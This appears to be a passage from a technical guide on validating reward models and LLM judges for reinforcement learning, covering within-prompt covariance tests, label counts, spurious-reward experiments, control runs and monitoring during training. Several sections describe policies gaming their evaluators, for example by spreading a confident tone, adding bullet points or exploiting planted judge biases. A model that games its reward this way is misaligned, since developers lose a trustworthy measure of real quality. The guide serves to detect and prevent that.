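A developer can test an evaluator before training by labelling a few hundred of the policy's own answers:

1. Draw a random sample of the training prompts, and sample several answers to each from the current policy.
2. Rate every answer exactly as the training program will, with the same judge prompt and rescaling.
3. Get a trusted label for every answer from graders who cannot see the ratings.
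4. Compute the covariance of ratings and labels separately for each prompt, then average over prompts.

For m answers to one prompt, the covariance estimate is

(1/(m − 1)) Σ (r̂ᵢ − mean r̂)(r*ᵢ − mean r*).

With two answers per prompt, the within-prompt sample covariance between ratings and labels is half the product of the rating gap and the label gap. If the average covariance across prompts is positive, a small natural-gradient step should raise the true reward. Dividing the covariance by the within-prompt standard deviations of ratings and labels gives a correlation that doesn't depend on either scale. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy on other prompts or other models' answers may be misleading, because the evaluator never rates those during training.

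### Why pooling the prompts misleads

Many developers instead put all the answers in one list and compute a single correlation. Suppose the list contains two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one.

| Prompt | True reward | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, first answer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Easy, second answer | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hard, first answer | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hard, second answer | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The pooled correlation is 0.8, but the evaluator scores the worse answer higher on both prompts. The pooled covariance of 0.08 is the sum of 0.09 between the prompts' averages and −0.01 within prompts, and only the within-prompt part affects the update.

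Real judges show a milder version of this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Its picks gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have given.

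Part of the problem was ties, because the judge gave both answers the same rating in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings clustered similarly among 12 judges. Preferred answers nearly always got high ratings, often above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Even the best judges changed their rating between runs a quarter of the time. A developer who finds many ties can try direct comparisons or average several ratings of each answer.

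### How many labels to collect

If ratings and labels are unrelated, the correlation measured on n independent comparisons has a standard error of about 1/√n. A true correlation of ρ is therefore two standard errors from zero when n is about 4/ρ², which is 100 comparisons for a correlation of 0.2, 400 for 0.1 and 1,600 for 0.05. With that many comparisons, the estimate will still fall below two standard errors half the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the chance of detecting the correlation to about 80%.

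A prompt with m answers provides m − 1 comparisons, so a developer can get about 100 comparisons from 200 labels (100 prompts with two answers each) or from 136 labels (34 prompts with four answers each). The second plan needs fewer labels, but errors on the same prompt tend to be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight verdicts provide only as much information about an error rate as about 1.7 independent ones. It is safer to treat each prompt's covariance as one observation and calculate the standard error from how much the covariances vary between prompts.

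A sample of 300 answers can't rule out rare errors. If an exploit appears in none of them, it could still occur in up to 1% of the policy's answers, at 95% confidence.

### Break the result down by feature

A high correlation between an evaluator's ratings and the true rewards can hide an error that training will amplify. Suppose a policy uses a confident tone in 10% of its answers to a prompt. The confident answers are correct 20% of the time, and the other answers are correct 50% of the time. The evaluator gives every confident answer 1.2, but it rates the others accurately, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correlation is 0.80, and the average true reward rises at first. But if every answer has its own parameter and training continues long enough, the policy will use the confident tone every time, and the average true reward will fall to 0.20, from 0.47 before training.

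A second covariance exposes the error. Let f(y) be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if not. Under the natural gradient, the feature's frequency changes at the rate

Cov(f, r̂) = Cov(f, r*) + Cov(f, e).

In the example, the true reward would make the confident tone rarer, at a rate of −0.027. The evaluator's error adds 0.09, so the tone becomes more common, at a rate of 0.063. The developer can estimate Cov(f, e) within prompts for any feature the policy can easily change, such as length, format, language, tone or agreement with the user. If the developer tests 20 features with a threshold of two standard errors, about one will exceed the threshold by chance, so the developer should confirm any finding on new answers.

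Editing answers can reveal an evaluator's errors on features that the policy rarely produces. The developer changes only that feature of an answer, such as its language or how confident it sounds, and compares the ratings before and after. The comparison needs no trusted labels if the edit leaves the answer's quality unchanged. The method also works for rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used rewrites of correct answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

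### Compare the two gradients

The covariance describes a natural-gradient step with a separate parameter for every answer. To get closer to the update that a language model makes, a developer can estimate the inner product of the true policy gradient g and the evaluator's policy gradient u. One batch of answers with trusted labels gives an estimate ĝ of g, and a separate batch with the evaluator's ratings gives an estimate û of u. Because the two batches are independent, ĝ · û averages to g · u over many repetitions.

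Using one batch of n answers for both adds

(1/n) (E[‖s‖² r* r̂] − g · u)

to that average, because the same sampling noise enters both estimates. For example, an evaluator that rates every answer 1 has an expected update of zero. Yet with the toy policy and one batch of 10 answers, the measured inner product averages 0.023, a third of what a perfect evaluator would get. The error can be much larger in a language model, where ‖s‖² adds up contributions from billions of parameters.

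Even with separate batches, the measured cosine is too close to zero, because noise makes both estimated vectors too long. If each estimate is three times as long as the true vector, even a perfect evaluator will have a cosine of only about 0.11. Each squared length can instead be estimated by splitting the batch in half and taking the inner product of the estimates from the two halves.

A gradient for 7 billion parameters takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Computing the inner product on a random one in 1,000 entries and multiplying by 1,000 gives the right value on average, with more noise. Using only the last layer is easier, but it can give the wrong sign. If the last layer contributes +0.02 and the other layers −0.05, the total is −0.03 and the full step lowers the true reward.

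Even an accurate estimate applies only to the current policy and the sampled answers, and it doesn't account for how Adam and clipping change the update.

A short pilot run includes all of these effects, but it needs to be long enough to produce a gain large enough to detect. When the pass rate is near 50%, detecting a five-point gain takes about 800 labelled answers from each policy, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 20,000. Even a clear gain may have a cause other than the evaluator.

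### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of bad reward. The model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training.

| Rewarded answers | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
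| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a LaTeX box | 13.8 |

Random rewards have zero covariance with correctness, but they produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards in Qwen. This did not hold for most other models. Llama and OLMo2 models usually stayed about the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen, the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected. On that test, every reward except the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

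Part of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making answers begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15 points but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

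### Three explanations

Without clipping, random rewards give an expected update of zero. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping makes the expected update nonzero. At the usual limit of 20% per round, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.08, so clipping favours what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, results varied widely by seed and did not reliably improve.

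In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and the same Qwen model often improved without it. A Llama model distilled from a reasoning model also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. But this cannot explain a steady rise, because the expected damage in their formula equals the full signal from correct rewards at every accuracy, so random rewards leave no signal on average. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, for example, both the damage and the signal are 3 units.

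The third explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. Neither model could do this for any problem on a newer benchmark. When the Qwen model was trained on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports small gains on the newer benchmark too, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That suggests training brought out something the model could already do.

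Memorised answers can't fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, doing this 16 times for each of two sets of answers. The later checkpoint, which had started a more specialised stage of pretraining, gained an average of 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9.

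The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but this is weak evidence by itself. Random updates raise some runs' scores and lower others, and picking the best run by its test score uses information about correctness that the rewards lacked. The average gains do not depend on this selection, and no explanation so far accounts for all of them.

### Control runs

These experiments suggest several comparisons to make before crediting an evaluator with an improvement:

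- Train with the evaluator's ratings shuffled among the answers to each prompt. This keeps their spread and ties but removes their information. Random rewards with the same pass rate are a simpler substitute.
- Train on format alone, for example by rewarding any answer in the required form.
- Test the untrained model with better prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original with a few worked examples in its prompt.
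- Repeat the comparison on another model family, and on test questions newer than the models.
- If trusted rewards are affordable for one run, use it to find out how much improvement was possible.

The gain over the shuffled or random run is the useful measure of an evaluator. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, majority voting added 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards. Correct rewards added 7.7 more than random ones, so majority voting provided about three quarters of the benefit that came from informative rewards. The format reward added less than random rewards did.

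Each control needs several seeds. If scores from runs with the same settings have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with five runs of each kind, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.9 points. A gap of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

### What benchmark scores predict

Published benchmark scores are a better substitute for these tests when the evaluator will select answers than when it will train a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the picks was 0.87. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. The exceptions were reward models with a different base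 model or different training prompts from the policy, which produced much worse policies even when they scored near the top of the benchmark.

One likely reason for the difference is that picking the best of 16 answers moves at most about 1.8 nats from the original policy, while PPO can move much further and produce answers that the benchmark does not cover.

| Benchmark score | Use of the evaluator | Evaluators | Relation to result |
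|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 113 | r = 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | Flat above a low threshold |
| M-RewardBench | GRPO | 17 | r² below 0.1 |
| CARE | GRPO | 17 | r² above 0.6 |
| Label accuracy on three benchmarks | RLHF | About 7 | r = 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Same, counting only sound reasons | RLHF | About 7 | r = 0.92 to 0.96 |

The M-RewardBench and CARE rows come from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which introduced CARE. A benchmark closer to the intended use can evidently predict much better, though CARE's designers also chose the tasks for the comparison. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its scores track the performance of trained policies better than other benchmarks do.

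The last two rows are from *R-Align*, in which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that explain their choices. The judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had similar scores on RewardBench 2 (87.9 and 88.5), but the policy trained on Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the policy trained on RRM-32B collapsed as its ratings rose. When the judges chose the right answer, RRM-32B's reasons were unsound 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a judge might prefer the kinder of two replies because it used bullet points, and a policy can then learn to add bullet points without becoming kinder.

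Checking a judge's reasons therefore looks worthwhile, but the correlations are uncertain. With seven judges, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. Lai and colleagues also trained several of the judges to give sound reasons.

Other work supports using benchmark accuracy only as a rough filter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that better judgments on open-ended tasks don't always lead to better results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. But in another, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate model added only 0.8 points to the trained policy's score.

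### What to monitor during training

The initial test becomes outdated as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded the policy for agreeing with its own majority vote. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. The developer should therefore repeat the covariance and feature tests on new answers. In another experiment they cite, policies found six of eight biases planted in a judge, after between 68 and 478 steps. With a check every 50 steps, the first check would have come before the first bias was found.

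Each check should also compare the average trusted label with the averages from earlier checks. With 200 pass/fail labels at each check, two averages near 50% must differ by about 10 points to be two standard errors apart. Using the same prompts every time reduces the noise. The labels should not all come from one strong judge. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained on reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled GPT-4.1 and did well on a popular benchmark. A second judge from another model family helps, but only people or a full test can catch an error that both judges share.

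Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite models trained on their own judgments that stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, while their first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Comparing results problem by problem, and counting the problems solved at least once in several attempts, reveals such losses.

Two common measurements, policy entropy and training reward, are less useful than they look. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's answers are, rose in some of Chen and colleagues' successful runs and fell in others. Training reward is hard to compare between runs. *CircuitLens* (2026) found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later test accuracy, but its runs used different problems, and harder problems give lower rewards.

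Rewording a policy's answers and rating them again is an easy extra check. Gupta and Joshi report that rewording one policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in ratings, so the evaluator had been rewarding wording for that part of the gain.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while trusted labels fall | The policy is exploiting an error | Stop, return to the best checkpoint, and label recent answers to find the error |
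| Ratings barely differ within prompts | Ties, or answers that have become too similar | Compare answers directly, average repeated ratings, or add harder prompts |
| Ratings differ, but their covariance with labels is near zero | The evaluator can't judge the policy's current answers | Refit it on new labels or replace it |
| One format, phrase or language spreads quickly | The evaluator overrates that feature | Test edited answers, then correct the evaluator |
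| Ratings drop after rewording | The evaluator rewards style | Rate reworded answers, or refit on pairs that differ only in style |
| One judge reports progress and others do not | The policy has adapted to that judge | Get human labels before continuing |
| First-attempt accuracy rises, but fewer problems are ever solved | The policy is losing alternative solutions | Return to an earlier checkpoint and strengthen the KL penalty |
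| Shuffled ratings work equally well | The gain comes from format, prompting or existing habits | Do not credit the evaluator; retest on new questions and another model |
| Ratings and labels both fall suddenly | The updates are too large or noisy | Lower the learning rate, restore clipping, or use larger batches |
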